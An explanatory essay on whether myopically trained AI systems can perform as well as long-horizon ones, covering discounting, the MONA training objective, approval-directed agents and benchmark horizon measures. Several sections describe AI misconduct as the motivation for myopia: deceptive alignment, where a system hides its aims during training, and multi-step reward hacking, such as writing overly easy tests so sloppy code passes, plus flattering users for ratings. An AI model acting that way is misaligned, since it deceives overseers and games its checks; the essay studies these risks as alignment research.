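# Can myopic AI systems perform as well as long-horizon ones?

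## What is a myopic AI system, and what would it have to match?

A myopic AI system is one that its developers optimise only for what happens in the next step of its work, or within the current short episode. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at the total reward over a whole task, so an action can earn credit for something good that happens much later. Myopic training gives no credit for such later results. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, regard this as a safety measure because a system that never gives up reward now for reward later has less reason to deceive the people who oversee it. The worry is that such a system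 would be less useful. Running a business or a long research project consists largely of doing things now for the sake of later, so a developer who removes that ability may end up with a product that is safe but too limited to attract users.

### Rewards, episodes and horizons

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent (the learner) that interacts with an environment (everything else) in a series of steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. Many tasks fall naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment resets, and the next episode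 starts independently of how the last one went.

A step has no fixed duration. It might be one voltage sent to a motor or, in an example from the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the decision whether to go to graduate school. For a chatbot, the natural step is one turn of the conversation.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is a sum of the rewards still to come. In the version that the textbook mostly uses, later rewards count for less:

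Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives right after the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39% of its full value. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate one, and this is how they take later rewards into account. A state's value depends on the rewards expected after it, so actions that lead to a high-value state get credit before those rewards arrive.

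When the discount rate γ is 0, every term of the return Gₜ after the first disappears, leaving only the immediate reward Rₜ₊₁. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". It does as well as a long-horizon agent if its actions affect only the immediate reward. In general, though, maximizing the immediate reward can reduce access to later rewards and so lower the total return.

One of their examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office, shows how. Its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and a robot that runs flat needs a rescue, which carries a reward of −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so suppose that a period of searching brings in 3 cans and a period of waiting 1, and that a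 search on a high battery has an even chance of leaving it low, and a search on a low battery an even chance of running it flat. A robot with γ = 0 searches until the charge is low and then waits for ever, collecting 1 can a period, because waiting earns 1 and recharging earns nothing immediately. A robot that weighs later rewards recharges, goes back to searching and averages 2 cans a period. This takes little foresight, since any γ above 0.4 is enough with these numbers.

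The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards an action's evaluation in training. A horizon of one step is fully myopic. Discounting shortens the horizon gradually by giving later rewards less weight, but a developer can also set a sharp cutoff. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a version that sums the rewards within a window of M steps and ignores any beyond it.

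A system whose code specifies a short horizon may still learn to optimise over a longer one. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the period that developers choose to call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes the system to optimise. These periods can differ. By Carlsmith's account, training pushes a language model to look beyond the next token (a word or a fragment of one), even if developers call each prediction an "episode", because the usual architecture also favours computation at one token that helps to predict later ones. He also reports an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which a standard algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give up reward in one episode for the benefit of the next, although its settings ignored all reward from later episodes. Developers who want a short horizon therefore have to check the details of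 the algorithm, and preferably test it.

### Four meanings of "myopic"

People use the word for at least four different things, and an argument that slides from one to another goes wrong quickly.

In myopic training, rewards that arrive beyond a short optimisation horizon never reinforce an action. The term describes the training procedure and does not directly describe how the trained system works internally.

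A finished system has myopic cognition if it does not choose actions for the sake of later payoffs, however it was trained. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) say that this is the property they care about, and that myopic training might produce it but does not guarantee it. They add that nobody yet knows precisely what the property is. To show how myopic training can fall short, Carlsmith imagines developers who reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A model that wants coins in the next ten minutes may earn the same reward as one that wants as many coins as possible over all time. If so, the reward does not favor either model, and which one emerges depends on something else, such as which goal is simpler for the training process to find. He compares this with human evolution, which produced a few people who worry about the consequences of their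 actions in a trillion years, even though it never selected anyone for those consequences.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses a stricter notion of myopic cognition. A model is myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain person would have answered, and non-myopic if it chooses its output by the consequences. On this definition, a chatbot that flatters its user to get a high rating this minute is arguably not myopic, even though its horizon is a single turn. A discount factor of zero corresponds to the weaker notion, in which an agent may choose its actions by their consequences, but only the immediate ones. Xu and Hubinger call this "time-limited" myopia.

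Giving a system only short tasks, such as finding the bug in a file, is a choice about deployment, though people often call such a system short-sighted. A system with long-run aims can do ten-minute jobs all day, and a system trained only on the reward from each single step can work through a long project step by step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a much-quoted figure also called a "time horizon", which makes the confusion more likely. METR's figure is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. It measures capability, whereas the optimisation horizon is the number of steps of future reward that counted during training. Either can be long when the other is short. A chess program trained on wins and losses has an optimisation horizon of a whole game but could not begin most of the tasks that METR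 sets. A model with an optimisation horizon of one step, where one step is writing an entire report, might complete a task that takes a person all day.

Last, when alignment researchers who favour myopia call a system "myopic", they mean one that can still reason about the future. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. The user asks an AI for a plan and then for the next move as events unfold. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the user can recognise a good move but not invent one, the AI's best way to earn that reward may be to suggest moves that actually lead to the billion dollars. To do this, it has to understand next year's markets extremely well, even though it doesn't care what happens next year. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that a myopically optimised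 agent may "know" how to cheat by setting up an undetectable trick that brings reward later but not choose to do it, because at that moment it does not "care" about the later reward.

Carlsmith's example depends heavily on the user's judgement. If the AI can persuade the user to reward bad plans, the user will get plans that look good but do not work. The example still shows that long-term planning ability can in principle be separated from long-term motives.

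### The button game

In a toy problem from Xu and Hubinger, an agent can choose whether to press a button in each episode. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The agent's only objective is reward.

An agent that considers only the current episode always presses, whatever happened earlier. Even if it pressed last time, it gets −9 for pressing again and −10 for not pressing. The totals below cover ten episodes and count only the rewards that arrive within them.

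| Policy | Episode 1 | Each of episodes 2 to 9 | Episode 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | +1 | −9 | −9 | −80 |
| Never press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press only in episode 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The best policy is to press only in the last episode, because the penalty then comes after rewards stop being counted. The myopic agent does worse than an agent that does nothing, and its loss grows with the number of episodes. It collects a total of 10 − 9N over N episodes, which is −890 over a hundred. A partly myopic agent can make the same mistake. If it discounts the next episode by a factor γ, a press is worth 1 − 10γ, so it will keep pressing for any γ below 0.1.

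Xu and Hubinger hope to build the agent that presses the button, because their concern is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has aims of its own but behaves as its developers wish during training, so that they leave those aims intact and deploy it, and it pursues them afterwards. Such a system accepts a loss now for a gain later, as does an agent that leaves the button alone. An agent that reliably presses the button has shown that it will not make that kind of trade, but it also scores 81 points less than the best available policy. The hoped-for safety and the lower score both result from the agent giving no weight to the next episode. A discount factor of zero therefore rules out harmless preparation, such as recharging a battery or testing code before building on it, along with the deception.

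A commenter under the post found the set-up odd because, in the textbook sense of an episode, an action in one should not change the reward in another. The reply was that the example needs this effect to show the difference between an agent that cares about later episodes and one that does not, since the two behave alike when episodes cannot affect each other.

The game is weaker evidence about whether myopic agents are safe than about how much performance they lose. An agent could be perfectly myopic and still never press the button, if its goal at each moment were not to press it. Xu and Hubinger concede that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. They think such goals are unlikely to matter in practice, because the goals are more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and there is no obvious way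 for training to produce them. They also describe agents that care only about the current episode's reward but still leave the button alone, because they expect their counterparts in other episodes to reason as they do.

Besides deception, the other main reason for wanting myopia is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return depends on at least two steps taken together. In one of their test cases, an agent first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. If its tests are correct but far too easy, a sloppy program will pass them. Under ordinary training, the good score at the second step reinforces writing easy tests at the first. With a horizon of one step, the second score cannot affect how the agent learns to write tests, even if no human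 notices that the tests were too easy.

This protection has limits, according to the same paper. Myopic training does nothing to prevent tricks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It removes the incentive for multi-step tricks that reinforcement learning would otherwise supply, but a model that learned to favor such tricks in some other part of its training may still carry them out. As the button game suggests, a brilliant opening move whose merit shows only later also gets no more credit than a corrupt one, unless someone recognizes its merit at the time.

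### What counts as keeping up

Safety alone does not make a proposal for building advanced AI useful. Hubinger remarks that doing nothing would be quite safe, but would not help at all compared with what would have happened anyway. His overview therefore evaluates each proposal on competitiveness as well as alignment, and splits competitiveness into two parts.

A proposal is training-competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its entire lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A proposal can meet one standard and fail the other. One method might produce an excellent system but take five years and ten times the usual budget, by which time everyone would be using something else. Another might be quick and cheap but produce a system that can't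 work on a project for more than an afternoon.

Neither definition includes a baseline for the myopic system, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. A fair and demanding baseline is the same base model (the general-purpose model that exists before this stage of training begins) trained on the outcomes of long tasks, so that only the horizon differs. Farquhar and colleagues follow this rule in their experiments, where the myopic agent and the ordinary one learn from exactly the same supervision. Comparing a myopic system with last year's model or an unaided person would be an easier test.

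The comparison also depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is the reward used in training, the myopic system loses almost by definition, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, because only the long-horizon system is trained to maximise total reward. But where the reward is a poor proxy for the task, some of the long-horizon system's extra reward may come from reward hacking, which doesn't help the user and may harm them. The performance that matters is how well each system does the task people wanted done, which can be hard to observe.

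Long-horizon systems are also hard to train. Carlsmith considers a model that should maximise a company's profit over the next year. To train it on real outcomes, the developer would have to let it act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat this many times, which would take too long. So for the longest tasks, a system trained on real outcomes may never exist. Carlsmith suggests that developers may instead assemble agents from components that weren't trained on the final goal, or reward short-term behaviour according to their own guess about where it leads. Hubinger adds that reinforcement learning in environments that are hard to simulate, especially those that involve the real world, could be very expensive compared with simple language modelling. These difficulties favour myopic systems on training costs, but myopic training requires judging actions before their results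 are known, which long-horizon training largely avoids by waiting for the results.

The amount of performance a myopic system has to recover also depends on the work. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that optimise for distant results, because people want things like "as profitable as possible in a year". He also thinks that systems without long-term goals could probably do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as running short experiments, drafting papers under supervision or looking for bugs in a codebase.

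There are three main proposals for supplying foresight that a task needs but the agent's own training does not provide. An overseer can immediately judge how useful an action is likely to be in the long run and reward the agent accordingly, which is the "non-myopic approval" in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). An oracle, a system that only answers questions and is not rewarded for what people do with the answers, can inform long-term plans that its users make and carry out themselves. A group of agents can divide a long task into short pieces, as in HCH, an idealised tree of people who each answer one question with help from copies of themselves, who answer its subquestions.

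## How much performance does a short horizon cost in theory?

The three proposals have to supply more foresight on some tasks than on others. The simplest case to study is an agent whose developers shorten its horizon without giving it any help. This agent loses no performance on some tasks and almost all of the achievable gain on others.

### The worst case

Suppose an agent must choose once between taking a reward of 1 now, which ends the task, and starting a project that gives no reward for n steps and then a reward of R. If the agent counts only rewards in the next M steps, where M is no larger than n, it compares 1 with 0 and takes the 1. When R is greater than 1, it gets R − 1 less than the project would have given it. It makes the same choice whether R is 2 or 2 million, so the loss has no general upper limit.

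Lengthening the horizon a little may not improve performance. If the project takes ten unrewarded steps, an agent with a horizon of ten does no better than a fully myopic one, but an agent with a horizon of eleven makes the right choice.

Unlike an agent with a sharp cutoff, an agent that discounts gradually will start a project with any delay if the reward is large enough. With discount factor γ, it values the project at γⁿR, so it starts the project if R is greater than 1/γⁿ. This threshold grows quickly with the delay. With γ at 0.9, the reward has to exceed about 2.9 if the project takes ten steps, 194 if it takes fifty and roughly 37,600 if it takes a hundred.

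The loss does have a limit if the rewards themselves have one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor that the task uses to score the agent, γ_eval, from the possibly smaller discount factor γ that the agent uses to plan. For an agent with a perfectly accurate model of its environment, and rewards that always lie between 0 and some maximum Rmax, they show that the loss is at most

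(1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)) × Rmax

A planner with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When γ_eval is 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible score is 100 Rmax. A fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, can lose up to 99 Rmax. Raising γ to 0.9 reduces the maximum loss only to 90 Rmax.

In a simple task, the loss can come very close to the first of these figures. The agent chooses between a tiny reward now followed by nothing, and nothing now followed by Rmax at every later step. The myopic agent takes the tiny reward. In most tasks the loss is smaller, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task that limit it when the model is accurate. Some of these features concern only the rewards, some only the way actions lead from state to state, and some the interaction between the two.

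### When the greedy choice is good enough

A fully myopic, or greedy, agent loses nothing if its actions affect only the immediate reward. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. For example, a website might choose an article for each visitor and record whether they click, where the choice doesn't affect who visits next. In general, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the state that follows. In a contextual bandit, the second part is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected immediate reward is also the best overall.

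Learning complicates this slightly. When a website has little data on its visitors' preferences, showing an article whose appeal is uncertain may lose some clicks now but provide information that brings more clicks later. Developers can build this experimentation into the training procedure, though, without making the agent itself optimize for later rewards.

Even when actions do affect later states, a myopic solution may exist. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three main conditions. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions.)

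- The reward in each period is the sum of a term that depends on the state and a term that depends on the action.
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the current state.
- The agent can go on repeating the best action for ever.

The first two conditions let the agent group its total reward by action. Each action contributes its own term now and the term for the resulting state in the next period. It contributes nothing after that, because the next action alone determines the state that follows. The agent can therefore work out once which action has the best combined contribution, and the third condition lets it repeat that action indefinitely.

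Suppose, for example, that a shop buys an item for 6, sells it for 10 and pays 1 to store each unsold item overnight, and that daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The shop's action is the stock level it orders up to each morning. Tomorrow's leftovers depend on that level and on demand, and each is worth 6 tomorrow because the shop doesn't have to buy it again. If the shop counts this value, it orders up to 80 and makes an average profit of 160 a day.

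Sobel calls a solution like this "myopic" because it comes from a problem that doesn't involve time, but it is less short-sighted than an agent with a one-step horizon. That agent counts only today's takings and costs, so it orders up to about 36 and makes about 112 a day. This is 30% less, entirely because the agent treats leftovers as worthless.

*A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* later corrected some oversights in Sobel's paper. It shows by example that the conditions have to be somewhat stronger, and gives versions that make the myopic policy optimal from every starting state. The starting state can matter because, for example, if the shop opens with 95 items in stock, it can't reduce its stock to 80 by ordering.

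Diminishing returns also limit how much a greedy agent loses, though the guarantee is weaker. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher studied choosing k items from a collection. They assumed that adding an item never reduces the total value, and that an item never adds more value after other items have been chosen than it would have added before (submodularity). Under these assumptions, picking the item that adds most at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

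The proof starts from the fact that, at any point, adding all k items of the best selection would close the whole gap between the current value and the best value. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that item. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k picks the remaining fraction is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than 1/e.

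Suppose, for instance, that a company can build two radio masts to serve 100 households. One site reaches 50 of them, a second reaches the other 50, and a third, in the middle, reaches 26 of the first site's households and 25 of the second's, for a total of 51. A greedy planner picks the middle site first, and the best remaining site then adds 25 households, bringing the total to 76. The first and second sites together would reach all 100. For two picks, the theorem guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 75% of the best possible total.

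Golovin and Krause later extended the guarantee to agents that see the result of each choice before making the next, as a doctor does when ordering tests. If an action's expected benefit is never negative and never grows as the agent observes more, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves on average.

The delayed project does not have diminishing returns. Its first step is worth nothing until the agent has completed all the others. Similarly, a key is worth nothing until the agent reaches the door it opens.

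### When a shorter horizon does better

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how its environment works. If it has to estimate this from limited data, a shorter horizon can improve its performance. Jiang and colleagues explain this benefit in terms of overfitting, which means choosing a complex hypothesis because it happens to fit the noise in a small sample.

In their analysis, an agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads. It then picks the policy that looks best under those estimates. If γ is 0 and no state has two equally good actions, the optimal policy is always to take the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead make no difference. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the agent's estimates. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and under mild conditions at least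 256 of them could be optimal once γ is close enough to 1. An agent that chooses from many policies using little data is likely to pick one that looks good only by luck.

This adds a second term to their limit on the loss. The first, given above, shrinks as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The second grows with the horizon, because a longer horizon increases both the number of candidate policies and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², but it halves each time the data quadruple. The best horizon is therefore usually between the shortest possible and the true one, and it lengthens as the agent gets more data.

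To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions each, where each action could lead to one of five states. For each problem, they created 1,000 datasets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions. They built a model from each dataset, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored every resulting policy with a discount factor of 0.99.

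In the plotted example, the loss fell at first as the horizon grew and then rose again. Averaged over all the problems, the best discount factor increased with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 sequences. By the rule of thumb above, that means looking about three steps ahead in problems where the score depends on about a hundred. Small discount factors did relatively badly when data were plentiful, and large ones did badly when data were scarce.

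They found the same pattern in RockSample, a standard planning benchmark whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. The agent had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. They tried planning depths of up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

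This is good evidence that a long horizon can hurt an agent that knows little, but it gives only limited support for myopic systems. The best horizon was short but averaged well above one step. The random problems also favor short horizons, because each action moves the agent at random to one of five states out of ten, so its influence probably fades within a few moves. And the advantage disappears as the model improves, so it should matter least for very capable systems, which are alignment researchers' main concern.

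A shorter horizon can also win when the agent knows everything. In an appendix to the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which the agent's only real choice is between an upper and a lower path at the start. A one-step agent earns 91, which is the best possible total, and a two-step agent earns −91. The following rewards produce those totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
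|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent compares +1 with −1 and goes up. The two-step agent compares −9 with +9 and goes down, which leads to the loss of 100. An agent that sees all three steps goes up. If the pattern continued, with each reward ten times the last and opposite in sign, the agent's choice would flip every time its horizon grew by one step.

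The one-step agent was lucky, as Farquhar and colleagues say of such cases. With perfect optimisation, no shorter horizon can beat the full one. But they had described the horizon as a dial that trades performance for safety, and the example shows that lengthening it slightly need not improve performance. Proving that it does would require strong assumptions about which tasks the agent will meet. Luck can also undermine the safety argument. An agent that looks M steps ahead might stumble into the set-up for a longer reward hack because the set-up happens to bring a high immediate reward. They regard this as much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, and unlikely in practice. That seems reasonable, since a hack that survives human scrutiny usually takes some planning.

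### How far ahead do benchmark tasks require an agent to look?

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to measure how far ahead an agent has to look in tasks that people actually use, rather than in worst cases or invented examples. They studied 155 problems from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on small grid worlds. They shortened many of the games so that a computer could list every reachable state, which left problems of 10 to 200 steps. None of the problems involves chance.

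They first considered an agent that chooses each action as if it will act completely at random from then until the episode ends. At every step, it takes the action with the highest average total reward under that assumption. This agent plays perfectly in 104 of the 155 problems, or 67%. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found a perfect policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

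The effective horizon extends this idea to harder problems. An algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each one with m random playouts to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. It then repeats the process from the next step. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while the algorithm still has at least an even chance of finding a perfect policy. With three actions, one step of search and nine playouts per action, H is 1 + 2 = 3. The number of steps of experience that the algorithm needs is T²Aᴴ, where T is the length of the episode. In the worst case any algorithm needs around T × Aᵀ/2.

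Laidlaw and colleagues found that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience for that game, while PPO needs fewer than 1.5 million. Across the benchmark, estimates based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, higher than estimates from any earlier theory the researchers tested.

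In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to each of the 155 problems by giving the previous action a 25% chance of repeating at every step. In more than half of the problems, choosing the action with the best average result under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best return.

Although most of these games need only a shallow, one-step search, that search optimises reward over the whole episode. The random playouts run to the end, so every later reward affects the average used to choose the current action. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which every correct action earns a reward of 1 immediately, and a variant that withholds all the reward until the end. The effective horizon is the same short length in both, but an agent that ignores distant rewards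 needs to look one step ahead in the first and all the way to the end in the second.

Their paper also contains the measure that matters for an agent with a shortened horizon, the "effective planning window" W. W is the smallest number of steps an agent can plan over and still play perfectly, if it maximises the reward within those steps and ignores everything later. The table compares W with k, the search depth needed when random playouts follow the search.

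| Problem | Length in steps | Search depth k with playouts | Planning window W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (one easy level) | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Gopher | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| Pong | 100 | 42 | 25 |
| MultiRoom-N6 (grid world) | 100 | 1 | 46 |
| Freeway | 70 | 1 | 66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 15 | 1 | 15 |

In Freeway, one step of search is enough if random playouts follow, but an agent without playouts has to count 66 of the 70 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for its rare rewards, it has to count all 15. Pong shows the opposite pattern, so the two measures do not always rank problems alike. W is a strict measure because it requires perfect play, so a shorter window might be nearly as good in some games. Even so, these results suggest that simply cutting the horizon would substantially reduce performance in many of these benchmarks. They also suggest that the missing foresight can be crude,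 since the average result of random play is often enough. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a fallible overseer could supply that foresight.

### Cheap and expensive tasks

A short-horizon agent doesn't necessarily lose much performance on a long task. A help desk that answers a thousand unrelated questions a day is close to a contextual bandit, as is a spam filter, because each decision has little effect on later ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a purely myopic agent is sometimes good enough. The comparison fails if today's choices affect who turns up tomorrow. A news site that shows every visitor the most tempting headline may maximise immediate clicks but drive its readers away.

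Some ordinary business decisions also have myopic solutions in simplified models, whose assumptions real firms will meet only roughly. Sobel (1990), in *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, finds such solutions for harvesting fish farms and for advertising by competing firms. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* adds models of revenue management and investment, and *Optimal myopic policies and index policies for stochastic scheduling problems* (1994) gives a sufficient condition for a myopic policy to be optimal in scheduling jobs. As with the shop, "myopic" here means that the firm can find the answer by solving a static problem, which may have to include a value for what the firm carries forward.

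Diminishing returns are common in tasks where the goal is broad coverage, such as choosing which sites to inspect or which papers to read for a survey. Each new choice tends to overlap with earlier ones, so picking the most useful option at each step rarely leads to a very poor result.

A short horizon hurts performance most on tasks where early work brings no benefit until much more work is done, or where an early choice uses up something the agent will need later. Building a factory is an example of the first kind, as is a research programme whose first two years produce only equipment and failed experiments. The second kind includes anything that depends on a budget or a reputation, because spending either one brings an immediate benefit and the harm comes later.

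Most large jobs include some tasks where a short horizon does little harm and others where it does a lot. In a software project, fixing unrelated bugs is close to the first kind, and it may take up most of the hours. Choosing how to store the data takes an afternoon, but the choice brings no visible benefit for months and constrains almost everything that follows. An agent with a short horizon could fix the bugs as well as anyone and still ruin the project by choosing a bad way to store the data.

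## Can an overseer's judgement replace the agent's own foresight?

An agent that ignores later rewards could still choose a good way to store its data if an experienced engineer reviewed the choice the same afternoon and scored it on how well it would serve the project. The engineer would predict the long-term effects, and the agent would only need to aim for a high score. How well this works depends on how accurate the engineer's predictions are and whether the agent can learn anything the engineer could not have worked out alone.

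### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed agents of this kind in 2014. He imagined an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes the action it expects to best achieve its own goal.

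Christiano thought approval-directed agents would cope better with mistakes. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice and fix the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. But Arthur acts on an idea only if it looks good to both of them, so his decisions are limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the best ones.

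Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano suggested that Hugh could penalise the gamble itself, or keep the lowest ratings for really bad decisions and give a safe detour a rating in between. If the detour earned 0.995, Arthur would take it, since crossing has an expected rating of 0.99.

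### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's proposal as having a similar aim to theirs, and turn the idea into a training objective with two kinds of reward. The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is whatever the task pays immediately. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. In each state s, training pushes the agent towards the action a that maximises

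rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

MONA trains the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's estimate of the action's future value. Rewards from later steps don't count. The overseer gives this estimate without waiting to see what happens, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would use the agent's expected future return, learned from past outcomes.

Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 5 and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately but leads to a later reward of 20. Without approval, a fully myopic agent chooses the first. With accurate approval, it compares 5 + 0 with 0 + 20 and chooses the second. It still gives no weight to later rewards, but the approval arrives immediately.

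The overseer's estimates can be wrong without changing the agent's choice. The true totals are 5 and 20, so if each estimated total is off by less than 7.5, the first stays below 12.5 and the second stays above it. An error that affects both totals equally makes no difference, even if the overseer overestimates every action by 100. But if the overseer predicts a later value of 4 instead of 20, the agent will take the 5 and get 15 less than it could have.

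### Can the agent do better than its overseer?

In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well such an agent can perform. One concerns "ideal" approval, which equals the reward (discounted in the usual way) that the best possible policy would go on to earn after the action. With ideal approval, the one-step agent is optimal over the whole task. In a task of fixed length, the reason is easiest to see by working backwards:

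- On the last step, nothing follows, so every action gets an approval of 0. The agent takes the highest immediate reward, which is the best choice.
- On the step before, each action's approval equals what perfect play would earn on the last step. The agent will in fact play the last step perfectly, so the sum of reward and approval is exactly what the action is worth, and the highest sum is the best choice.
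- The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

In principle, a short horizon therefore rules out no task. This is of limited help, because an overseer who could give ideal approval would already know the best action in every state and could tell the agent what to do.

The other result requires only a competent expert. If approval equals the reward the expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from any starting state.

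To see why, suppose the agent takes one step and the expert finishes the task. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the expert's later reward. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the expected total is at least as high as if the expert had worked alone. If the agent takes two steps before handing over, the only change is that it takes the second step instead of the expert. By the same argument, this cannot lower the expected total. The same holds for each further step, until the agent does the whole task.

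MONA can do better than a perfect imitator, which would only match the expert, because the expert may not always take the action their own predictions favour. Suppose a job has two steps, and the expert always follows the standard procedure, which earns 3 on each. A quicker method earns 5 on each. A third option is to use the first step to prepare, which earns nothing but makes it possible to earn 20 on the second. The expert would follow the standard procedure on the second step whatever happened on the first, so every first action gets an approval of 3.

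| First action | Immediate reward | Approval | Sum | Best achievable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by the book | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Use the quicker method | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Prepare | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The agent uses the quicker method twice and earns 10, compared with the expert's 6. It misses the 20 because the expert would never have used the preparation. In general, this kind of approval lets the agent find improvements that help even if the expert takes over afterwards, but not plans that depend on later steps the expert wouldn't take.

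A second round of training would fix this. If approval equalled what the new agent would later earn, preparation would get an approval of 20, because the new agent would take the 20 if it had the chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats each such round as one step of policy iteration, a standard method for finding optimal policies. But this requires knowing how well the latest agent would do. If the developers find out by running it and recording its rewards, they are in effect doing long-horizon training, one round at a time.

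### What do the overseer's errors cost?

The agent is guaranteed to match the expert only if approval equals what some real policy would earn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that acting on arbitrary estimates carries no such guarantee. If the estimates are nearly right, the damage is still limited.

Suppose the overseer estimates the most reward that the agent could earn from each state onwards, and is never off by more than e. With discount factor γ, the limit follows in three steps:

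1. The estimate for the next state enters the sum multiplied by γ, so the total for each action is off by at most γe.
2. The agent may overrate a bad action by γe and underrate the best one by γe. Its choice therefore costs at most 2γe, if it plays perfectly from then on.
3. It may not play perfectly from then on, because it can make a similar mistake at every later step. If L is the largest possible loss from any state, then L is at most 2γe + γL.

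Rearranging gives

L ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ)

Singh and Yee published this bound in 1994. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a version for agents that take risk into account. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term for agents whose model of the environment is also wrong.
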